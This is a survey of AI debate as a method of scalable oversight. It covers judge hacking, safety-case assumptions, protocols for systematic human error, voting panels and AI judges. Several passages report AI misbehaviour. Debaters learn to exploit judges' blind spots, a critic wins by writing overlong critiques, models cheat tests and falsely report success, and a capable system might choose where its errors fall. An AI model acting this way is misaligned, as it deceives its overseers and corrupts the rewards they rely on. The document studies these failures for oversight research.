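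A debater can learn to exploit a judge's weak spot without knowing about it or intending to. For example, a model might happen to steer towards a kind of flawed step that the judge misses in one out of every 1,000 debates where it has the wrong answer. Suppose steering always wins, while the model's ordinary dishonest arguments win 20% of the time. If training makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it wins, the ratio of steering to ordinary dishonest arguments grows fivefold in every round.

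| Round of training | Share of dishonest arguments that steer | Judge accuracy against them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 11% | 71% |
| 4 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 | 76% | 19% |

The numbers are invented, and they don't account for the honest debater also learning and perhaps getting better at explaining the steps that judges misread. But they show why a test before training can be falsely reassuring. The judge's accuracy hardly changes in the first two rounds.

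Training models on human approval has had a similar effect on real people. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained this way than before. Random mistakes could not explain the rise, because a judge who errs at random accepts wrong answers at the same rate whatever they contain. The model must have found features of an answer that reliably misled people, such as evidence that looked relevant.

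Automated alignment research (AI systems doing research meant to make later AI systems safe) could suffer from the same problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when developers train a system for human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be errors a human would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The pressure to mislead reviewers is greatest when no good answer is available. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but a system that can't solve a task can still earn a reward only by satisfying whoever checks it.

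AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined models trained on their own verdicts about answers, without reference solutions, and found that they learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more accurate. Judge hacking doesn't always require long training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that picking the best of ten drafts was enough to produce it in certain cases. Developers could use the same method to look for a judge's weak spots with little compute before they start a training run.

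### What the safety case for debate assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for a system trained through debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The research agenda of UK AISI, where they work, reduces it to four claims that a developer would have to defend:

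1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the debaters play it well enough.
3. The system will behave in much the same way once people are using it.
4. For safety, it is enough that the system answers correctly most of the time.

The judge matters most for the claim that the game rewards correct answers. This claim can fail even if every debater plays perfectly, because a perfect player would also exploit the judge's mistakes. It is also in some tension with the claim that the debaters play well. Training the debaters more thoroughly strengthens the developers' case that they have mastered the game, but it also makes them more likely to have found the judge's mistakes.

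Whether it is enough to be right most of the time depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 1% are wrong, but only ten of the answers could lead to serious harm. If the errors are random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. If the system can control where its errors fall, all ten could be wrong while overall accuracy stays at 99%. UK AISI calls this the worst case for safety. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, which would not hold for a sufficiently capable system that chose them strategically. The institute suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single one is decisive, but this doesn't help when one dishonest answer could cause the harm.

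The agenda lists systematic human error as an open problem. People may be consistently wrong about particular topics, or there may be reliable ways to manipulate them on any topic. The institute wants a debate protocol that keeps debaters from asking a human judge questions the judge would systematically get wrong, even when nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

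UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial solution. It starts from an assumption about people: they are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. In the protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob gets an extra power. Before the debate, he chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions as ones where the human might be mistaken. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. To keep him from marking everything, the rule may mark only a few of the questions *x* that come from some agreed distribution *μ*, meaning a list of possible questions and how common each one is:

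$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

If Alice is defending a false statement by relying on human mistakes, Bob can replace exactly those wrong answers with the right ones, and her argument fails. If her statement is true, she can still win, but only with an argument that survives any set of replacements Bob is allowed to make. In the earlier example, where 200 of 300 studies of a drug were favourable, the majority would still stand if Bob reversed three answers, but a proof that needs all of its 100 steps would fail if he reversed one.

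The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, the protocol may protect only against sets of mistakes that Bob can describe efficiently. He also has to know, or be able to work out, where people make mistakes.

Choosing the distribution *μ* is harder. It could describe the questions that people normally receive, or the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have trained. UK AISI points out that these could be very different. People might be right about 99% of normal questions, while trained debaters bring most of their disputes to strange questions that fall almost entirely within the other 1%. Developers would then learn little about the verdicts used in training by measuring human accuracy on normal questions. They can always read the debates to find out which questions trained debaters ask, but training against the judge tends to undermine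 the assumption that people are rarely wrong about those questions.

Using normal questions as the standard can also give Bob too much power, as a commenter on the proposal pointed out with an example from computing. The drug debate has the same problem. If the 300 studies together make up only one in 10,000 of the questions people normally receive, and *ε* is 1%, Bob is allowed to mark all 300 and replace every answer. Alice would lose even though she was right and no human had made a mistake.

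Bob's rule also has to cover a vast number of possible questions, so he can't write it out. UK AISI adapts a technique from cross-examination, saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins. The judge's side can ask the copy whether it would reject a given question, resetting it each time so that it can't adapt, and can test it on questions drawn from *μ* to confirm that it rejects few of them. However, the copy would need to have thought about a great deal in advance. Building the rule during the debate might avoid this, but different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions, and it isn't clear how to divide Bob's limited rejections between them.

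Nobody has a good way to set *ε* either, since the questions that matter most have no answer key. The discussion of the proposal suggests that developers could compare ordinary judges with larger and more expert teams who take longer. It also suggests raising *ε* until the AI system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. This second method would find the most caution that still allows progress, which may be less than developers need.

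Experiments could help establish what to assume about human judges. AISI suggests testing whether training improves when developers give more weight to judges' confident verdicts, and whether giving judges more time to reflect helps. Both should reduce random error, but they would reduce systematic error only if judges felt less sure, or changed their minds, on the questions they usually get wrong. AISI also worries that people who audit AI systems for rare failures struggle to keep paying attention because almost everything they see is fine. Debate judges could have the same trouble if training succeeds and most of the arguments they read are sound.

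### Two error rates for a person who checks

Formal theories of debate usually treat the human's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow the person to make mistakes. Their model has one AI system and no opponent, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate. The person questions a claim as follows:

1. The person chooses something to check, and the AI supplies the details.
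2. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim.
3. If it passes, it counts as evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.
4. If the person runs out of time before then, they reject the claim.

The model separates the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check from the chance that the person performs the check wrongly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*. The organiser may also perform the check wrongly by misreading the schedule.

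Suppose that a check misses the problem in a false claim half the time and that the person carries out 5% of checks wrongly. Suppose also that the AI always answers adequately and that the person accepts a claim after it passes a fixed number of checks. A false claim then has at most a 55% chance of getting through a round.

| Passed checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
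|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 3 | 17% | 86% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves a person with limited time less time for each check. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still be better than one large one. In an example about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), five small random checks met both targets, for false claims and for true ones, whereas doing the whole multiplication with the same effort did not. They assumed how demanding each task would be and did not measure it. Their simulations used an AI model in place of the person, so the human error rates remain unknown.

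The guarantee against false claims holds whatever the AI does, but only if the two error rates hold after every possible conversation. An AI whose answers influence the next question could lead the person to the checks they do badly. Zhang and colleagues have the person make a standard check, such as checking a randomly chosen requirement, with a probability fixed before each round, because the AI can't steer a random choice.

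However, random checking takes a lot of work. If a schedule has 200 requirements and one conflict, the organiser has to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. An honest opponent who has spotted the conflict could point the organiser straight to it. Debate reduces the work by letting the debaters choose which step to check, but this also gives a dishonest debater a chance to exploit the judge.

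### Training debaters against a fixed AI judge

In experiments with AI judges, researchers have observed judge hacking and found that debate reduced it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports experiments at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers used the answers for measurement but not for training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a smaller judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

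In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the main version of debate, Bob, the same model in another role, wrote a critique that the judge also read. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

As the theory predicts, Alice's reward in the baseline kept rising while the accuracy of her answers improved at first and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less informative about whether an answer was correct. Averaging eight votes from the same judge reduces its random errors but not the errors that all eight share.

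With Bob's critiques, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The two-point gain is small, and debate took longer to reach its peak. Avoiding the collapse matters more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

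Debate produced this result only after the researchers limited how much Bob, the critic, could write. In early runs without a limit, he hacked the judge, which favoured longer text, by writing much longer critiques, and he won on almost every problem. This kind of judge hacking also ruins Alice's training, because she gets almost no reward whether her solution is right or wrong, and so gets no information about which solutions are better. Limits of up to 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the game balanced. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such measures. The drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

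They contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy also rose but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. In that experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the researchers had shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two teams used different models, problems and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

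*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes debates in which agents of varying strength reveal parts of an image to an AI judge. When the judge stayed fixed, its accuracy with a single adviser (consultancy) fell as the agents grew more capable, while its accuracy with debate stayed level. But debate did barely better than showing the judge several random selections of the image and combining its verdicts. When the judge also trained and could adapt to the agents, debate and consultancy were about equally good. In this setting, adding an opponent seems mainly to have made the judge harder to exploit, without helping it answer questions it otherwise couldn't. That protection is still valuable if judges can't adapt.

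### How much of this applies to people

The same mechanism should apply to people, because training will exploit any recurring error, whoever makes it. Wen and colleagues showed this with human evaluators and a single model. Human judges may also share the weakness Bob found, since Liu and colleagues' detective debates gave weak evidence that longer arguments sway them.

A pool of human judges might be harder to exploit than a fixed AI model. A fixed model has the same weak spots in every debate, while people differ, may notice a trick after seeing it a few times, and can warn each other about it. But training can require far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would probably train a model to predict human verdicts, as they do in RLHF. Debaters trained against that model could exploit its errors as well as those of the people it imitates.

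Mathematics was also a convenient test because the judge could solve many of the problems without help. The researchers had the answers, so they could see the hacking. A person supervising an AI on open-ended research may be much further behind the AI, and nobody would have an answer key to show that the judge's accuracy was falling.

None of the human experiments described so far fills this gap, because none trained AI debaters at length on the verdicts of human judges. The more encouraging results also come from short debates. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both limited each debater to at most 150 words a turn, and their judges may have benefited from the same kind of limit that kept the AI judge reliable. But people may not benefit in the same way as the AI judge, since Carro and colleagues' debates helped human judges but did little for most AI judges.

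Developers who train debaters with human judges could still look for signs of hacking. They could give a slower, more expert team a sample of the disputed steps early in training and another sample later. If the team disagrees with the judges much more often on the later sample, the debaters have probably found a weakness in the judges. The team would miss any mistake that it shares with the judges.

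## Panels of judges and AI models as judges

An expert team can audit a sample of verdicts, but every debate still needs a judge. To rely less on a single human judge, developers can ask several people to judge the same debate and combine their verdicts, or use an AI model as the judge.

### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group is less accurate, so the best jury is one person.

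A majority of three is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three who are each 60% accurate is right 65% of the time, while a vote of three who are each 45% accurate is right only 43% of the time. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of their debates about hidden stories, so majority votes of three would be right 93% of the time under the same assumption. Voting would more than halve the errors of judges this accurate, but it does little for judges who are close to guessing.

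The assumption most likely to fail is that judges err independently, because people often share a mistake. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of ordinary questions, but on only 35% of questions where a common misconception supports the wrong answer. With equal numbers of each, the judge is 60% accurate overall. A panel of such judges would do better than a single judge on the ordinary questions and worse on the misleading ones.

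| Judges in the panel | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | Each right on 85% of ordinary and 35% of misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 61% |
| 7 | 71% | 39% | 59% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 50% |

A panel of 101 judges who share a misconception gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong. Each judge is 60% accurate, so if their errors were independent, the panel's majority vote would be right 98% of the time.

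Judges of the same debate also read the same transcript. Two attentive judges can outvote a careless one, but a larger panel still won't see a quotation that the honest debater left out.

### Three people voting on one debate

Carro and colleagues tested voting with people who had already judged debates alone. They sorted participants from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but never met. They combined each group's verdicts by simple majority and by a vote weighted in proportion to each judge's confidence after the debate. Under the weighted rule, a judge whose confidence is 90 out of 100 outvotes two judges at 40 and 45.

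| Who decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| 72 groups, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| 72 groups, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| 127 people who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 105 people who then talked to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

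Both kinds of voting gained 19.4 points, more than any other method in the study (*p* = 0.028 for each). Most of that gain comes from the debate. Among individual group members, 19.9% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% switched the other way, a net improvement of 13 points. When accuracy is near 50%, a three-member majority vote gains about 1.5 points of accuracy for every point its members gain, so 13 points becomes about 19.

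Comparing groups with individuals after the debate is a fairer measure of what voting adds. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, 190 of 324 judges (58.6%) were right after reading. The jury theorem predicts 62.8% for groups of three such judges, very close to the actual 62.5%. Voting therefore added about four points but used three times as many people. With only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The further gain from weighting votes by confidence amounted to two groups.

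Voting helped groups in which most members held the right general view of the topic, but not groups in which most held the wrong one. Half the groups were of each kind. After the debate, groups with a mostly right view were correct 83% of the time, compared with 70% for single judges who held the right view. Groups with a mostly wrong view were correct 42% of the time, compared with 44% for single judges with the wrong view.

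This result depends on the even split, which Carro and colleagues arranged. If 80% of the public held the wrong view of a topic, about 90% of randomly chosen panels of three would have a mistaken majority. At the accuracies above, those panels would be right about 46% of the time, and single judges about 50%. The inputs come from small groups, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a panel can do worse than one person on subjects where a misconception is most widespread. Weighting by confidence would help only if the people with the misconception were less sure of themselves.

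### Talking it over

Judges could also discuss the debate before deciding. Carro and colleagues put 127 people who had each read a debate into chat rooms of two to four. A researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to speak and closed each room after three to ten minutes. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100, so the discussion made people surer but no more accurate, much as questioning a single adviser had.

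The researchers had reason to hope for more, because in an experiment they cite by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues, one minute of small-group discussion improved on the combined answers of people working alone. One likely difference is that the debate judges knew little about the topics and had all read the same transcript, so they had little new to tell each other.

In another version, each human judge discussed the claim with two AI models, one assigned to each answer, without learning that they were AI models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference well within chance, and confidence rose by five points. The discussion was in effect a second short debate on the same question.

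### AI judges with and without hidden information

Judging debates at the scale of training would take people a great deal of time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the human judges completed 448 debates at roughly 11 minutes each, or 82 hours in total. At that pace, 100,000 debates would take about 18,000 hours with one judge per debate and 55,000 with panels of three. AI judges remove most of this human work. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, compared with 507 from people.

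Kenton and colleagues ran the widest comparison of AI judges in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played the debaters. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the nine sets, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

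When judges could not see the text, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better than when it guessed from the question alone. But every judge was most accurate when it read the text itself. A judge that can read the material should therefore be given it, and debate should be used only where that is impractical.

Without hidden information, the results on the text-only questions depended on the judge:

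- Gemma 7B was more accurate alone than with debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, was less accurate with debate than alone.

These models are much weaker than today's, so the pattern is more useful than the scores. It fits the idea that debate helps most when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, although the gain was small even then.

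Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading. In two, the judge focused on an incomplete part of the question. Debate relies on the judge being able to recognise an error once somebody has found it, and this judge often failed to do so on the logic puzzles.

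The researchers suspect that training is partly to blame, because developers train models mainly to answer questions directly and seldom to weigh two opposing speakers. Telling the judges to reason step by step made no difference or lowered accuracy, possibly because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and neglected the debaters' better arguments. Showing the judges worked examples did not help significantly either, but training models specifically to judge debates might.

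### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues had eight AI models of various sizes judge the same technology debates that had made people more accurate. The models responded differently from the human judges.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
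| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the dishonest debater could lower their accuracy more than the honest one could raise it. The reverse is true for a person who has never heard of exascale computing.

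The three small models at the bottom of the table strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Carro and colleagues showed them every debate twice, once in each speaking order. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. In Liu and colleagues' study, human judges of detective debates also seemed to favour the first speaker, though by less. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable preference for either position when Carro's team tested it with assigned beliefs.

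### Giving AI judges human beliefs

If AI judges make the kinds of mistakes people make, they could replace people in experiments on bias. Rahman and colleagues tried this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They gave GPT-4o a description of each human judge, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the claims as that person would. With debate, these imitation judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about the judge's persona and 78.5% when they did. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, 70.7%. Every kind of judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

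The imitation judges were therefore more accurate than the people they imitated, which already counts against them as stand-ins. The researchers also compared verdicts on the same claims. If two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* make unrelated mistakes on questions with two answers, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If their errors were unrelated, human judges with 70% accuracy and imitation judges with 77% or 78% accuracy would agree on about 61% of debate verdicts. The imitation judges agreed with the people they imitated on 66.1%, only about five points more. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges on 67.9%, ten points more than its accuracy would predict. Giving the model a person's beliefs raised its accuracy after debates but did not make its verdicts more like that person's. In consultancy, though, the persona raised agreement with the human judges from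 52.2% to 64.7%.

Carro and colleagues more directly instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general view of a topic. Debate then pushed some models further towards the view they were given. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6% with a false view and rose from 86% to 99% with a true one. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the same way by smaller amounts. But with a false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% and GPT-4o from 18% to 27%. People who held a false view had gained more than any of these models.

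The comparison is not quite fair to the models. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions conflict. A model that stayed wrong may have been following the first one, whereas a person's false belief comes from what they have read and heard. The models also probably had the correct information already, even when assigned a false belief, so the debate couldn't teach it to them.

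People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. In the experiments with groups of AI judges, however, judges assigned a false view were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so keeping only their confident verdicts would have favored the wrong ones.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges make large panels affordable, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned a bare majority of each panel either the true view or the false one. After the debate, three-judge panels voted for the right answer 95.5% of the time when most members had been assigned the true view, and 12.1% when most had been assigned the false one. The corresponding human groups had scored 83% and 42%. Overall, the accuracy of three-judge AI panels rose from 50.5% before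 the debate to 53.8% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Panels of seven reached 56.3%, which was not significantly better than panels of three.

Discussion between the copies did not improve accuracy, and forcing them to agree lowered it. When the judges could discuss the debate for three rounds and then each give a verdict, accuracy went from 50.5% to 50.0%. When they had to reach a single verdict, it fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of that fall is due to scoring, because the 4.1% of panels that never agreed were counted as wrong. The rest seems to come from conformity. In panels that did not need to agree, 25% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed sides during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed sides.

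In these panels, minority judges with the true view gave up the right answer more often (26%) than minority judges with the false view adopted it (18%), even though the judges with the true view were more confident. The difference could be due to chance, but it goes against the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least among identical judges who argue on equal terms.

Panels that mixed five different models did better. Discussion after the debate improved seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the right answer (28%) than away from it (11%). Different models may know different things, so one can contribute a fact the others lack. But the researchers also gave the mixed judges varied demographic personas, so either change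 could explain the improvement. They did not test voting in mixed panels.

The mixed panels are the best evidence so far for the diverse juries that Voudouris and colleagues proposed as a defence against judge hacking. A debater who has learned one model's weakness may not persuade the other four. But the experiment used fixed debates, so no debater could look for a weakness that all five models share.

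### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which an AI judge gains from debate when it can see all the information. Their tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong, so the proposer alone was a stronger baseline than the single adviser in most consultancy experiments.

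A judge who approved everything would look accurate whenever most solutions were right, so the researchers scored judges with a measure called macro-F1. For spotting wrong solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,C}{2\,C+M+R},$$

where *C* is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, *M* the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *R* the number of right solutions it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for right solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

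The critic helped with three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
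| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested its objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Every debater was better at verifying solutions than at writing them, so this difference alone did not predict which pairs would benefit.

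The gain came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the more valuable improvement for training, since accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not close the gap in the programming tests.

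Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores after debate were within three points of the critic's own, so a judge who simply copied the critic would have done about as well. Copying is safe only when the critic is honest. These critics had no reward for deceiving anyone, so checking them mattered less than it would if they were trying to win.

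The researchers suggest testing both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. These tests would be just as useful with human judges. An experimenter could measure whether the critic beats an unaided person on questions with known answers, then see whether people test its objections or merely repeat them. Human judges also need something they can test, such as the checked quotations in the hidden-story debates.

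### Cooperation in place of debate

A weak judge might do better if the two advisers settled their disagreement between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this idea, which they borrowed from human mediation. They selected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The procedure had four steps:

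1. Each adviser gives an answer and an argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives a verdict.

Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure and 49.2% with ordinary debate, in which the advisers could not change their answers. They scored 57.0% when they read two independent arguments from advisers who did not respond to each other, and 19.6% when they worked alone. In a separate comparison with one pair of advisers, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with cooperation than with debate. Two stronger tiers of judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points higher with debate.

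The low score for debate deserves some attention. One of the two advisers was always right, so a coin toss between them would have scored 50%. These judges got nothing useful out of the debates, and cooperation helped mostly by taking the decision away from them. If *q* is the judge's accuracy when the advisers still disagree, overall accuracy is approximately

$$P(\text{advisers agree on the right answer}) + q\,P(\text{advisers still disagree}).$$

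The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, so *q* hardly mattered. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Someone who always trusted the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the cooperative procedure, but would have had to know in advance which adviser was better.

Cooperation therefore helps the weakest judges because it relies on them least, and its safety depends on the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer. They argue that dishonest models would defeat both debate and cooperation. Debate still offers one protection, because opposed debaters have a reason to expose each other that advisers lack when they share the goal of agreeing.

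### What AI judges can tell us about human ones

AI judges are most informative about people when both need the debate for the same reason. When the answer depended on a hidden text, neither people nor models could know it in advance, and debate helped both. In the technology debates, the models already knew most of the answers and the people did not. Debate made people better judges on these topics but made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, so an experiment with only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about people.

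Experiments with AI judges can also lead developers to overestimate how well people judge, as the imitation judges in the COVID-19 study would have done.

Some findings about AI judges are worth testing on people because they concern the debate more than the judge. If the honest debater never mentions the decisive fact, no judge will see it. If a critic knows no more than the judge, its opinion can't add much. For the price of a small human study, researchers can run thousands of AI trials that vary the number of rounds, the length of the arguments or the strength of the critic, then try the few promising versions on people. The arithmetic of majority voting is also the same for people and AI models, but researchers have to measure separately how much the members' mistakes overlap in each kind of panel.

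An AI judge can't reproduce the strength of a person's real beliefs, their boredom by the fiftieth debate, or the point at which they give up trying to follow an argument. Kenton and colleagues left open whether people could follow and accurately judge the arguments of much stronger AI systems. AI judges also respond to social pressure differently from people. In the discussions after the technology debates, 10% of the human judges changed their answers, while the AI judges' behaviour depended heavily on who was in the majority and whether they had to agree.

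The direct test is to give human and AI judges the same debates and compare their verdicts on each one. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges, with or without personas, disagreed with human judges on about a third of the debates. If those verdicts had been training rewards, replacing the human judges with AI judges would have rewarded the other debater in those debates.
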